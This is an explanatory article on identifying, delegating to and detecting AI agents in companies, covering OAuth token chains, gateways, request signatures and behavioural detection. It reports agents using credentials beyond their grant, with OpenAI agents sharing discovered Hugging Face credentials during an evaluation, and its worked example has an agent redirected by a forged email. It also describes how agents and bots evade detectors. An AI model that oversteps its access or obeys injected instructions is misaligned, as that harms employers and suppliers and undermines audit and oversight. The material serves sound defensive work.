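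Canale and Soulis cite an IBM study in which breached organisations with a lot of unapproved AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. But those organisations may have had weaker security in other respects, so the figure doesn't show that blocking unapproved AI would have saved them the money.

Supporters of quick approval reply that employees whose agents are blocked still have the work to do. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices and web interfaces, where the company can no longer see even part of what they do. Agent Detector therefore shows employees a notice about the company's policy and leaves the agent running. Ahmed also thinks policy should adapt to this use of agents "instead of trying to hunt it down or ban it". The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the places where unapproved agents appear also produce useful work.

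The evidence against bans is no better. In a survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. But the survey can't show how many others the rules stopped. Canale and Soulis also cite a modelling study in which prohibition left risk close to where it started. Such a result depends heavily on how the model assumes people react to a ban. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a ban, and include AI use on personal devices.

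I think whether to block an agent depends on what it can reach. An agent that can redirect supplier payments should stop until someone has reviewed it, even if invoices go out a few days late. Blocking one that summarises public documents gains little and may teach its user to hide the next one. Entra's settings allow this kind of split. A company can let employees accept low-impact permissions for applications from verified publishers, or it can require an administrator to approve every consent, which Graeber calls the safest option but a burden on administrators.

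Either policy can fail. Ahmed says employees set up these agents in five minutes, so the team won't see much of their use if approval takes six weeks. Blocking an agent on the laptop doesn't remove the access its vendor holds elsewhere, so the team also has to revoke the grants and keys.

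## Giving an agent its own identity and carrying it through a chain of calls

When a security team decides to keep an agent it has found, someone has to choose which login it will use. A bad choice is hard to fix later because nobody can reliably add missing names to old log entries.

### Four kinds of login

An agent can use an employee's identity, a shared service account, an identity of its own, or a new identity for each running copy, called an instance. The accounts agent might have thirty instances running at once, each working on a different clerk's request.

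| Login | What an investigator can prove from the log | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's identity | Someone or something used Marsh's login | No set-up, but the agent has all of Marsh's access |
| Shared service account | Something used the account | Little set-up, but cutting off one program cuts off the others |
| One identity per agent | The accounts agent made the change | Someone must create, restrict and eventually retire an identity for every agent |
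| One identity per instance | A particular run of the accounts agent made the change | Software must issue identities automatically and record which agent each one belonged to |

Giving each agent instance its own identity still doesn't show that Marsh asked for the work. The credential also has to carry her name, which is what delegation is for.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises against both employee logins and shared accounts for agents. It distinguishes identity separation, which gives the agent a login separate from any person's, from permission separation, which limits that login to the rights the agent needs. A company can do either without the other. If the accounts agent had its own name and all of Marsh's rights, the log would correctly record which program changed Brandt's bank details, but the agent could still have changed them.

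AWS recommends a dedicated role (a login with a set of permissions) for each type of agent. Programs on AWS can sometimes switch roles, so an agent with its own role might still take on one intended for people. AWS also recommends an organisation-wide rule against such switches. The rule identifies agents by a tag on their roles. Not every log entry includes the tag, so AWS suggests that investigators first search for a naming pattern such as `agent-role-`.

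Most of the work of giving each agent its own identity is this kind of administration, which is presumably one reason shared accounts remain common. Giving each instance its own identity also creates many more identities to manage. If forty clerks each give the accounts agent 25 tasks a day, and every task starts a new instance, the company would issue 1,000 identities a day, or 250,000 in a year of 250 working days.

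Giving each instance its own identity would let an investigator tell the one that read the forged email from the other 999 that ran that day. Marsh's name in the log would already rule out most of the others. The instance's identity matters more when one person runs several tasks at once, or when an agent works overnight without a user.

A simpler arrangement is to give the agent one identity and add a run number to each login. AWS allows something similar, because a program that takes on a role also names the session. AWS recommends including the agent's identifier in that name, along with the parent agent's if one agent takes on the role of a sub-agent.

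### What counts as one agent

Before a company can give every agent an identity, it has to decide what counts as one agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, discussed this in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from the meeting that the field hasn't always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it. Agents are also unusually easy to multiply. In a webinar described in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the digital-identity group Kantara discussed agents that people can clone at scale and that may exist for seconds or indefinitely.

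No standard defines when copies of an agent should share an identity, but a company can ask which copies it would approve, restrict and switch off together. If two subsidiaries run the accounts agent with the same owner, tools and permissions, one identity is enough. If only one copy can change bank details, it should have its own identity, because the company may want to stop it and leave the other running.

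The same test applies to sub-agents. A sub-agent that logs in to the finance system needs its own identity, but one that only summarises text for its parent can share the parent's identity, with a run number to distinguish it.

An agent's identity is harder to manage when the agent changes over time. The accounts agent got a new model on 1 September but kept its name and permissions. Fiske's group calls a related risk "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. Issuing a new identity with each model would make the agent's history harder to follow, so it seems better to keep the identity and log the model version.

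### Credentials that expire

Workload identities usually rely on short-lived credentials, because a company with thousands of identities could not cancel each credential by hand. The platform that starts a program confirms the program's identity, and the program receives a credential that expires within minutes or hours. This leaves no permanent password for a developer to paste into a script or for an attacker to find a year later.

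Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't prevent theft. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment works for another half hour on average. A thief needs only one request to change a supplier's bank account, and the change would be logged under the accounts agent's name rather than the thief's.

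The remedy is to bind the token to a cryptographic key that only the agent holds. The agent must then prove with its requests that it has the key, so a stolen token is useless without it. OAuth already includes a method for this, DPoP, and the IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative in September 2026. Neither would have helped against the forged Brandt email, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has its own key.

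Agents can also use credentials that nobody gave them. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 agents took part. They discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. If hundreds of agents can use the same credential, a log entry that identifies only the credential can't show which agent acted.

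Short-lived access tokens are inconvenient for slow tasks. If the accounts agent waits two days for a supplier to reply, its token will have expired. The agent can exchange a refresh token for a new access token, but the refresh token lasts longer and is itself worth stealing. South wants companies to renew credentials without giving agents more access than they need, and to make sure they can revoke an agent's credentials promptly.

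### Acting for someone or as someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the main existing standard for putting both names in a token. It covers impersonation, in which the agent's token identifies only Marsh, and delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her.

The authorisation server, which issues access tokens, can restrict an impersonation token to one system, a few minutes or a single use. That may limit what a misled agent can do, but the log entry will still contain only Marsh's name.

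For delegation, the exchange would go like this at Marsh's company:

1. Marsh logs in and receives a token that identifies her. This will be the subject token. It may include a field called `may_act`, which names the accounts agent as a program allowed to act for her.
2. The accounts agent obtains a token that identifies itself, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a token that works at the finance system, with particular permissions.
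4. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Marsh.
5. If the answer is yes, the server returns a new token, the issued token, and the agent presents it to the finance system.

Once decoded, the issued token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "exp": 1789382760,
  "scope": "invoices:read suppliers:write",
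  "sub": "h.marsh",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` field holds the issuer, and `aud` holds the system for which the token is valid. `exp` holds the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 10:46 UTC on 14 September 2026. `scope` holds the permissions. Marsh is the subject (`sub`), and the accounts agent is the actor (`act`).

A company can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. If the agent sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible under the standard. Even if the agent also sends an actor token, the authorisation server's settings determine whether the issued token names both parties. A security team can check this by decoding a token from a test run and looking for the `act` claim.

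The exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old ones, either. If the company cancels Marsh's login at 10:43, the agent's token may keep working until 10:46, because the standard lets each company decide whether a cancellation carries over. This is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

### When a sub-agent takes over

Suppose the accounts agent leaves changes to supplier records to a sub-agent. It passes the sub-agent a token that names Marsh and the accounts agent. The sub-agent sends this to the authorisation server as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token, and receives one with these fields (leaving out issuer, audience and expiry):

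```
{
  "scope": "suppliers:write",
  "sub": "h.marsh",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous agent. Each additional agent adds a level of nesting, so the earliest agent is always innermost. Marsh remains the subject throughout.

Under the rule in Jones and colleagues, a system that receives the token must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Any earlier actors are "informational only". If the finance system follows the standard, it therefore can't refuse the change on the grounds that the request came through an agent that reads outside email.

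A company that wants such a rule has to apply it earlier, when the sub-agent asks for its token. At that point the accounts agent is still the current actor in the subject token, so the authorisation server can take it into account and refuse permission to change suppliers. After one more hand-over, the accounts agent would be an earlier actor, and the company would have to rely on having already narrowed the permissions. South notes that such chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions at each step, so the company would probably have to design its own.

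A token's record of earlier actors is useful to an investigator, but it is weaker evidence than the record of the current one. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed addition to the standard, warns that an issuer doesn't independently authenticate earlier actors just by copying their names into a new token. Marsh's company could check the list of names against the authorisation server's log of the two exchanges, but an outside company would have to take the list on trust.

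### Where the chain breaks

A correct token doesn't guarantee a useful log entry. The finance system may receive both names but record only `sub`, so the entry reads `user=h.marsh`. That is the same entry an agent impersonating the user would leave, even though the company set up delegation.

Products also differ in which name they put in `sub`. In a custom pattern that AWS describes for Cognito, its login service for applications, `sub` identifies the agent and `onBehalfOf` identifies the user. A log that kept only `sub` would omit Marsh instead of the agent. If the names were meaningless strings such as `7c1e`, an investigator who assumed the wrong convention could confuse the user with the agent.

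Some systems log an application ID, `client_id`, which a security team may mistake for the agent's name. If a company registers its agent platform as one application and runs thirty agents on it, all thirty have the same ID. McGuinness's proposal keeps the application, the subject and the actor separate, and software that follows it must not assume that the application is the actor when no actor is present. In a blog post, he argues that such facts belong in the protocol, "not institutional memory". The employee who remembers which agent used which application ID may have left before anyone investigates.

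Automatic registration creates the opposite problem by filling the log with many different IDs that nobody can match to the inventory. The Model Context Protocol's approach let any program register with a server and obtain credentials, which South criticises for producing large numbers of anonymous clients.

Both names can also disappear at a server between the agent and its target. South wrote in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol hadn't fully standardised how a tool server logs in to the system behind it, and that companies often relied on custom solutions. If the tool server uses its own account, the finance system's log shows only the tool server.

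Identifying an agent gets harder when a request leaves the company. Suppose the accounts agent looks up an invoice in Brandt Paper's customer portal. The name `accounts-agent` is unique at Marsh's company, but Brandt may have an agent of the same name. McGuinness would therefore identify each actor by both its name and the organisation or system where that name is valid. In his example, an agent books a trip for an employee called Alice. The request passes from her employer to an outside booking company, which issues its own token. Alice remains the subject, and the booking tool becomes the current actor.

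This gives both companies a common format for the names, but they still have to agree on which agents may act for which employees. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for one trust domain (roughly, one organisation's systems) and a few hand-overs. South similarly finds that current OAuth works well for an agent using internal tools but may fall short across domains.

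Many older systems have no field for an actor. Suppose the company keeps some supplier records in a ledger program that accepts only a user name and password. The company could give the accounts agent an ordinary user account in the ledger, but that account would identify only the agent, not Marsh. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, raised this kind of case on an IETF mailing list when he asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens.

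A task may also have several employees behind it, or none. Marsh and Dobbs, who have different permissions, might both instruct an agent in a shared chat channel, and South found no popular protocol for such agents. If no employee is behind a task, as may happen with an overnight run, the agent should appear as acting for itself, under its own permissions. Putting its owner's name in `sub` to fill the field would create a false record.

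### Recording the link at a gateway

When the target system can't store both names, the company can store them on the way there. A tool gateway is a checkpoint through which an agent's tool calls pass. It receives the token with both names, records them under a reference number and then logs in to the old ledger with an account of its own. If the ledger has a comment field, the gateway can put the reference number there:

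```
gateway  10:42:06  ref=7f3a  agent=accounts-agent  on_behalf_of=h.marsh  tool=update_supplier  supplier=2093
ledger   10:42:07  user=svc-gateway  action=change_bank_details  supplier=2093  comment=7f3a
```

An investigator can match the two entries by reference number. Without a comment field, the investigator has to match them by time and supplier number, which fails if the clocks disagree or if two requests about the same supplier come within a few seconds of each other.

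The method depends on only the gateway being able to use `svc-gateway`. If an administrator also knows the password, a ledger entry under that account could be the administrator's work. Even then, a ledger entry with no matching gateway record is a sign that somebody bypassed the gateway. The agent must also have no other route to the ledger, such as an old API key.

AWS's gateway similarly uses its own role and passes the user's details on to later services, without ever logging in to them as the user. This works best where those services can read the details.

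A gateway also encourages companies to trust whatever has passed through it. In Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity-software company Gluu, objects that modern security design tries to avoid this assumption. He wants every service to check requests itself and log its decisions. That is better for systems that can support it, though Schwartz concedes that people would need more help to use all the resulting data. The old ledger can't support this arrangement, so the gateway is probably the company's best option there for now.

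### How far the standards have come

Token exchange is an IETF Proposed Standard, so it has been through public review and companies can build on it now. Most of the newer work is in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. As Flanagan points out, a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the OAuth group discusses it.

In ordinary token exchange, the authorisation server may let an agent act for Marsh because of a company rule she has never seen. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes that she approve a specific agent instead. According to WorkOS, a login-software company, the agent later proves its identity with an actor token, and the server checks that it is the agent she approved. The resulting token identifies the user, the application and the agent.

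McGuinness's actor profile would make tokens more consistent between products. It also labels the type of actor, such as `ai_agent`, so the finance system could apply stricter rules to agents than to other software. A companion proposal, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds a signed receipt for every hand-over to record which issuer added each actor. These receipts would make the record of earlier actors in the chain stronger evidence.

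The profile also covers transaction tokens, which carry the details of one request through an organisation's internal systems. In the Alice example, the booking company issues a transaction token when its booking tool calls another internal service. If the token included an actor field, the last service in the chain could still detect that an agent was involved.

Kühlewind (2026) sets out a broader approach in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. She argues that logs, tracing systems and authorisation each capture part of what happened, but organisations have no common way to connect the parts. She proposes a shared format for audit records and a way to pass audit information along with each request. An architecture draft on the IETF site would connect the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. For the Brandt payment, that could mean one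 record format for evidence otherwise spread across the mail server, the agent's program and the finance system.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more favoured adapting them. Ryan Galluzzo, head of NIST's identity programme, said the agency would begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing delegation.

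| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Proposed Standard |
| OAuth actor profile | Individual draft of April 2026, due to expire on 1 November 2026; McGuinness is its only author, and it had no formal IETF backing in July |
| Transaction tokens | The OAuth group's general specification was still a draft when McGuinness wrote; the actor fields for agents are a further proposal |
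| On-behalf-of draft | Last version August 2025; expired on 26 February 2026, according to the record for Dissanayaka and Senarath |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Concept paper and summary of responses; baseline requirements still to come |
| AUDIT | The IETF declined a first request for a session on 6 July 2026, as the record for Kühlewind shows; a preliminary session followed in November |

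The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject merits a working group. The IETF scheduled a discussion of a draft charter and barred presentations of technical solutions, so a standard from this effort is still a long way off.

IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher asked at a June OAuth meeting how the group should decide which AI drafts to take up, because there was too much for one person to read. A company that builds its logs around one of these drafts may have to rebuild them. It can reduce that risk by using token exchange where its systems support it, and by storing the employee, the agent and the instance under its own field names. If a new standard later renames `act`, the company will only have to change the step that reads the token.

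### What the employee's name reveals

Putting Marsh's name in every token discloses it to every system that receives one. Flanagan worries that services could link several agents' activities to each other and to the person behind them. Her example is someone who wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions to the agent would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites that person visited.

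A system can check authority without learning who granted it. Jones and colleagues advise companies to include only the minimum necessary data in a token, and note that this may mean leaving the user anonymous or pseudonymous. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes formats that disclose the full chain of actors, part of it, or only the current actor. That draft could keep the names of internal agents from outsiders, but the employee's name needs separate protection.

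Marsh's company could identify her to the Brandt portal as `employee-4821` instead of by name, and keep the list that links the two. It should use a different number for each outside organisation. Otherwise, the organisations could compare records and tell that they were about the same person. Replacing her name would also slow an investigation, because Brandt would have to ask Marsh's company who the employee was. If the company had lost the list, neither could find out.

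The objection is weaker inside the company. The finance system already records Marsh's name when she changes a supplier herself, so naming her when an agent does it reveals little more. A searchable collection of everything she has asked an agent to do would reveal more, so the company should restrict who can read it.

### Permission without intention

Even the best of the three log entries for the Brandt change couldn't show that Marsh wanted it, and a valid token can't either. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* points out that even a perfectly scoped token gives little assurance if an attacker's instructions have redirected the agent that holds it. In Biometric Update's conference report, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity-check vendor iProov, raised a similar concern about agents that can show valid authentication although nobody has verified the specific intent.

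No arrangement of `sub` and `act` changes this, but a company can make the permission narrow enough that the gap matters less. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* discusses an OAuth extension that can describe a permission in detail, such as four hours' access to one quarter's purchases by certain customers, for one purpose and with no right to pass the access on. Marsh's request needed permission to seek payment of one invoice to the account already on file. With a token limited to that permission, the finance system would have refused the change of bank details without anyone having to work out what she meant.

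Narrow permissions don't help when the task itself is risky. If Marsh had asked the agent to update Brandt's account from the latest email, it would have needed the same permission that let it enter the false number. The company could then have the gateway show her the old and new account numbers and hold the change until she confirmed it. Her confirmation would be evidence that she intended the change, which the token can't provide.

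Such confirmations have to be rare. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will start approving them by reflex. Marsh could tolerate a prompt for each change of bank details, but if she also got one for each email search, she would soon click without reading. Even if she read the prompt carefully, she might still believe the forged message, and the record would then correctly show that she approved the wrong account.

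## Telling an agent from a person when both use the same login

Delegation tokens help only if the agent requests its own token. An agent working in Marsh's browser doesn't need one, because it can use the session she has already opened.

When Marsh logs in to the finance system, she types her password and confirms the login on her phone. The system then gives her browser a session cookie, a secret string that the browser attaches to every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. If she has installed an extension that can click and type for her, its requests carry the same cookie and come from the same laptop, network address and browser. The finance system therefore logs `user=h.marsh` whether she or the extension clicked.

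Desktop and terminal agents inherit access in much the same way. A desktop agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a computer where Marsh has already logged in to everything. A terminal agent can run commands with whatever credentials a developer's tools have stored.

Ahmed told Help Net Security that in most logs such an agent "just looks like that person being very busy". Heavy activity can also suggest a stolen login, as in ITWeb's example of an executive whose agent sends hundreds of Slack messages a day. In the Arkose Labs survey of enterprise leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*

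The remedies below run from the strongest proof to the weakest.

| Remedy | What the record can prove | Who must cooperate | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account, ideally on a separate machine | Something used the agent's account | The application's administrator and the employee | The agent keeps using the employee's session |
| Signed declaration | A holder of the agent vendor's key signed the request | The vendor and the receiving system | The request arrives unsigned, like most others |
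| Label from the local program | A program claimed to be the agent | The vendor and whoever stores the label | The entry looks like the employee's own |
| Inference from behaviour | The activity resembled an agent's | Whoever runs the website or manages the laptop | Only the ordinary log remains |

### An account or a machine of its own

The company can give the agent its own account in the finance system, which puts a different name in the log. It can also run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own browser and files, to keep it away from Marsh's cookies.

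Each measure is weaker without the other. An agent that has its own account but runs on Marsh's laptop might still use the session she has open in another tab. An agent that runs in a virtual machine but uses Marsh's login still produces entries under her name, so an investigator would have to pick them out by the machine's network address. This works only if the finance system records addresses and Marsh never uses the virtual machine herself, even to help the agent past a login screen. As with the gateway's account, no person should know the password to the agent's account.

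The main drawback of giving the agent a separate account is inconvenience. The company may have to pay for another licence and grant access to each mailbox and system the agent needs. An extension in Marsh's own browser works within minutes, which is presumably why she installed it. A separate account on another company's system also requires that company's cooperation, so Brandt Paper would have to offer a second login to its customer portal.

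### A signature on each request

An agent that stays in the employee's session can still identify itself as an agent. An existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, lets software sign chosen parts of the HTTP requests it sends to websites, and Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

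The method uses a pair of keys. The agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose that Marsh's browser agent comes from a vendor at `agent.example` and opens an invoice in Brandt's portal:

1. The vendor publishes its public keys in a file at a standard location on its website.
2. The agent prepares the request and selects the parts to sign. They must include the portal's name or the full web address of the page, as well as the location of the vendor's keys.
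3. The agent adds a creation time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and the tag `web-bot-auth`, and signs all of it.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a request.
5. The portal fetches the vendor's public keys, or uses a stored copy, and picks the one with the matching identifier.
6. The portal checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it can log the vendor's address as the source of the request.

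Shortened and with extra line breaks, the request would look like this:

```
GET /invoices/2093 HTTP/1.1
Host: portal.brandt.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1789382520; expires=1789382580;
                 keyid="q7Xd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Kp3v...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the location of the keys, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and the times, and `Signature` holds the signature. Here `@authority` stands for the portal's name, and the signature is valid for one minute.

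The portal now has evidence of both parties, since the cookie identifies Marsh and the signature identifies the vendor's agent. But a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether Marsh authorised the request. Web Bot Auth doesn't authenticate human users or define delegation. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to an individual, because websites could use them to track that person.

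The minimum signature is also too limited for a payment system because it covers the site's name but not the page, the action or the content. Anyone who copied a signed request could reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. For a change of bank details, the finance system should require a signature that also covers the page, the action and a digest of the content (a short code computed from it), because the content includes the account number.

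When a person and an agent share a browser, the browser must sign only the requests that the agent causes, a problem the draft leaves open. If it signs everything, Marsh's own clicks will look like the agent's. If the private key is on her laptop, she might also be able to extract it and sign a request herself. The signature is better evidence when the agent runs on the vendor's servers and the employee never handles the key.

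Some companies already support the method. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* quotes Anchor Browser on a partnership that lets developers release verified browser agents. Google Cloud's *Monitor agent traffic* describes a dashboard that recognises agents by a Web Bot Auth signature, or by their stated name and network address. An old finance system wouldn't need code changes, since a proxy in front of it can check the signatures. But Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a program or someone avoiding detection.

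### Labels from the program on the laptop

A vendor that doesn't want to manage keys can have its program add an unsigned label, such as a product name in the request's User-Agent header or GitHub's marker on code written by an agent. This is easy to do and works well for sorting the activity of honest agents. But another program can copy the label, and an agent can leave it out, so the label won't settle a dispute about who changed Brandt's account.

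Security software on the laptop can help tell an agent from a person because it records which program started which. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) uses such records from a week in June to trace commands back to coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. An investigator can therefore often separate an agent's terminal commands from the ones a developer typed, even if the agent doesn't label them.

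Knowing whether an agent or a person took an action also helps explain alerts. Sophos, a security company, found that harmless agents set off rules written to catch intruders. One agent tried to download a legitimate installer, was blocked, and switched to another tool, much as an attacker would. Sophos still argues that some of these actions are risky whoever performs them.

The method is much less useful in a browser. Marsh's click and her extension's click both reach the finance system through the same browser program, so the company can't tell them apart using a record of which program started which. The extension would have to report its own clicks, and the company would have to match that report with the finance system's entry.

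### Clues in behaviour

If no account, signature or label distinguishes the agent from a person, the remaining evidence is how it behaves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded 56 students and seven browsing agents using it, with 1,000 runs per agent. The agents included ChatGPT Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. All of them booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum.

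Browser details such as screen size and fonts distinguished agents from people poorly. A classifier using them scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no errors, partly because several agents on the same computer produced identical details. A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse movement scored above 0.999. Some agents inserted whole passages at once, and those that typed were much faster and more even than the students. Cloudflare's bot detection identified one of the seven agents.

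Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, show why existing products struggle. They trained four kinds of detector to sort visitors into humans and bots. Three of them misclassified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent, which the researchers attribute to coincidence. When they added a separate category for agents, the detectors missed no agents.

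That perfect result comes from an easy comparison. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agents did tasks such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. All the agent sessions also used Claude with one automation tool, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the telltale pattern to the tool, not the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. In their tests, Claude changed how it entered text just because the instructions told it to type.

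People can resemble agents too. Akamai, another company that protects websites, found that agents often paused for two to three seconds between mouse actions. The people its model mistook for agents had usually opened a page, clicked one link and left, much as a manager does when logging in to approve a single invoice.

These methods need a script on the page that records mouse movements and typing. A company can add one to its own website, but adding one to a purchased finance system requires the supplier's help and means recording employees' every keystroke. Ordinary logs allow cruder tests of timing and volume. Ahmed points out that no employee reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3 am, or accepts a calendar invitation a second after it arrives. Neither test would have caught the change to Brandt's account, which was a single request on a Monday morning.

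### Why a good detector can mostly be wrong

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day. A detector catches 90% of the events that agents cause and wrongly flags 1% of those that people cause. How far anyone can trust a flag depends on how common agents are:

| | Agents cause 2% of events | Agents cause 0.1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| Events caused by agents | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 18,000 | 900 |
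| Events caused by people | 980,000 | 999,000 |
| False flags (1% of these) | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| All flags | 27,800 | 10,890 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the right-hand one, human events outnumber agent events so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of human events produces eleven times as many false flags as correct ones. For 95% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 human events if agents cause 2% of all events, and about one in 21,000 if they cause 0.1%.

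Laboratory tests are far too small to establish error rates that low. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their sessions for testing, including about 109 human sessions, and their best classifier made no mistakes on them. With so few sessions, the true rate of false flags could still be almost 3%. At that rate, if agents caused 2% of sessions, fewer than half of the flags would be correct even if the detector caught every agent.

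Some employees will probably get more false flags than others. Someone who dictates text or pastes from templates may trigger the detector every day, so a tenth flag on that person adds little evidence of an agent beyond the first. Other evidence can make a flag much more reliable. If the company knows that Marsh's agent causes half of the events under her login, and the detector's error rates hold for her, a flag on one of those events is about 99% likely to be correct.

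A detector is therefore good enough to select accounts for a closer look, or to trigger an extra confirmation before a risky action. It can also estimate the share of events that agents cause. With 27,800 flags in a million events, the flag rate is 2.78%, and the estimate is (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2%. But the estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the detector really flags 1.5% of human events, the same number of flags implies that agents cause only about 1.4% of events.

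A flag isn't enough evidence to discipline an employee or to name an agent as the actor in the audit log. The company should store the flag in a separate field, with the score and the detector's version. The absence of a flag doesn't prove that a person acted, since in the 2% case the detector misses 2,000 agent events a day.

### What vendors saw on public websites

Companies face the same problem when customers send agents to their websites. Arkose Labs and Cequence, which sell protection against harmful automated traffic, published measurements of the problem in 2026.

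Arkose Labs classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. Stojan reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose classified as legitimate in the third quarter carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose says on its website that the rest had a verified signature.

*The Forrester Wave Just Confirmed What We Have Been Building Toward* (Modi, 2026) describes how Arkose Labs, Modi's employer, sorts traffic. Some agents identify themselves through published network addresses and signatures. For the rest, the company uses device details, mouse behaviour and responses to challenges to separate legitimate agents from malicious ones. In a June press release, Arkose said it judges intent by behaviour, not identity.

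Outsiders can't check those judgements, because the published figures don't include each visitor's true identity or purpose. Even so, the 97.7% is fairly robust. People whom Arkose mistook for agents would inflate it, since people don't sign their requests. But if 300 of every 1,000 sessions were such mistakes, 677 of the 700 real agent sessions would still have no disclosure, which is 96.7%. The 77.4% is less robust, because it depends entirely on Arkose's idea of a legitimate visit. Both figures also leave out agents that Arkose failed to notice. Arkose calls agents that drive a real browser on a real machine "the trickiest", though it says their timing gives them away.

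Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes an example from Cequence of an agent that looked like an ordinary browser. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic reached a telecom carrier's website. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication (an extra login check, such as a code), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

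A browser update made them detectable. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none on it to around 98% in about 48 hours. Cequence concluded that one operator was updating a whole fleet of browsers in the cloud. This seems reasonable, but the account names neither the carrier nor the platform, and the link to the new agent appears to depend on timing. Update speed also wouldn't reveal an agent in Marsh's browser, which updates when her laptop does.

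Attackers also pose as agents. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors, so Cequence identified them as an attempt to break into accounts with stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of visits Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

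Cequence's figures by agent name need similar care because any bot can claim a name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were searching for keys and other secrets, but Cequence cautioned that the figure didn't implicate Perplexity. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* provides some independent evidence that bots commonly use false names. Fastly, which also protects websites, compared visitors' network addresses with those of the AI companies they named and counted about 6.3 million false claims in one day. Roughly 1,600 addresses accounted for 94% of the false claims, so most of them probably came from a single campaign.

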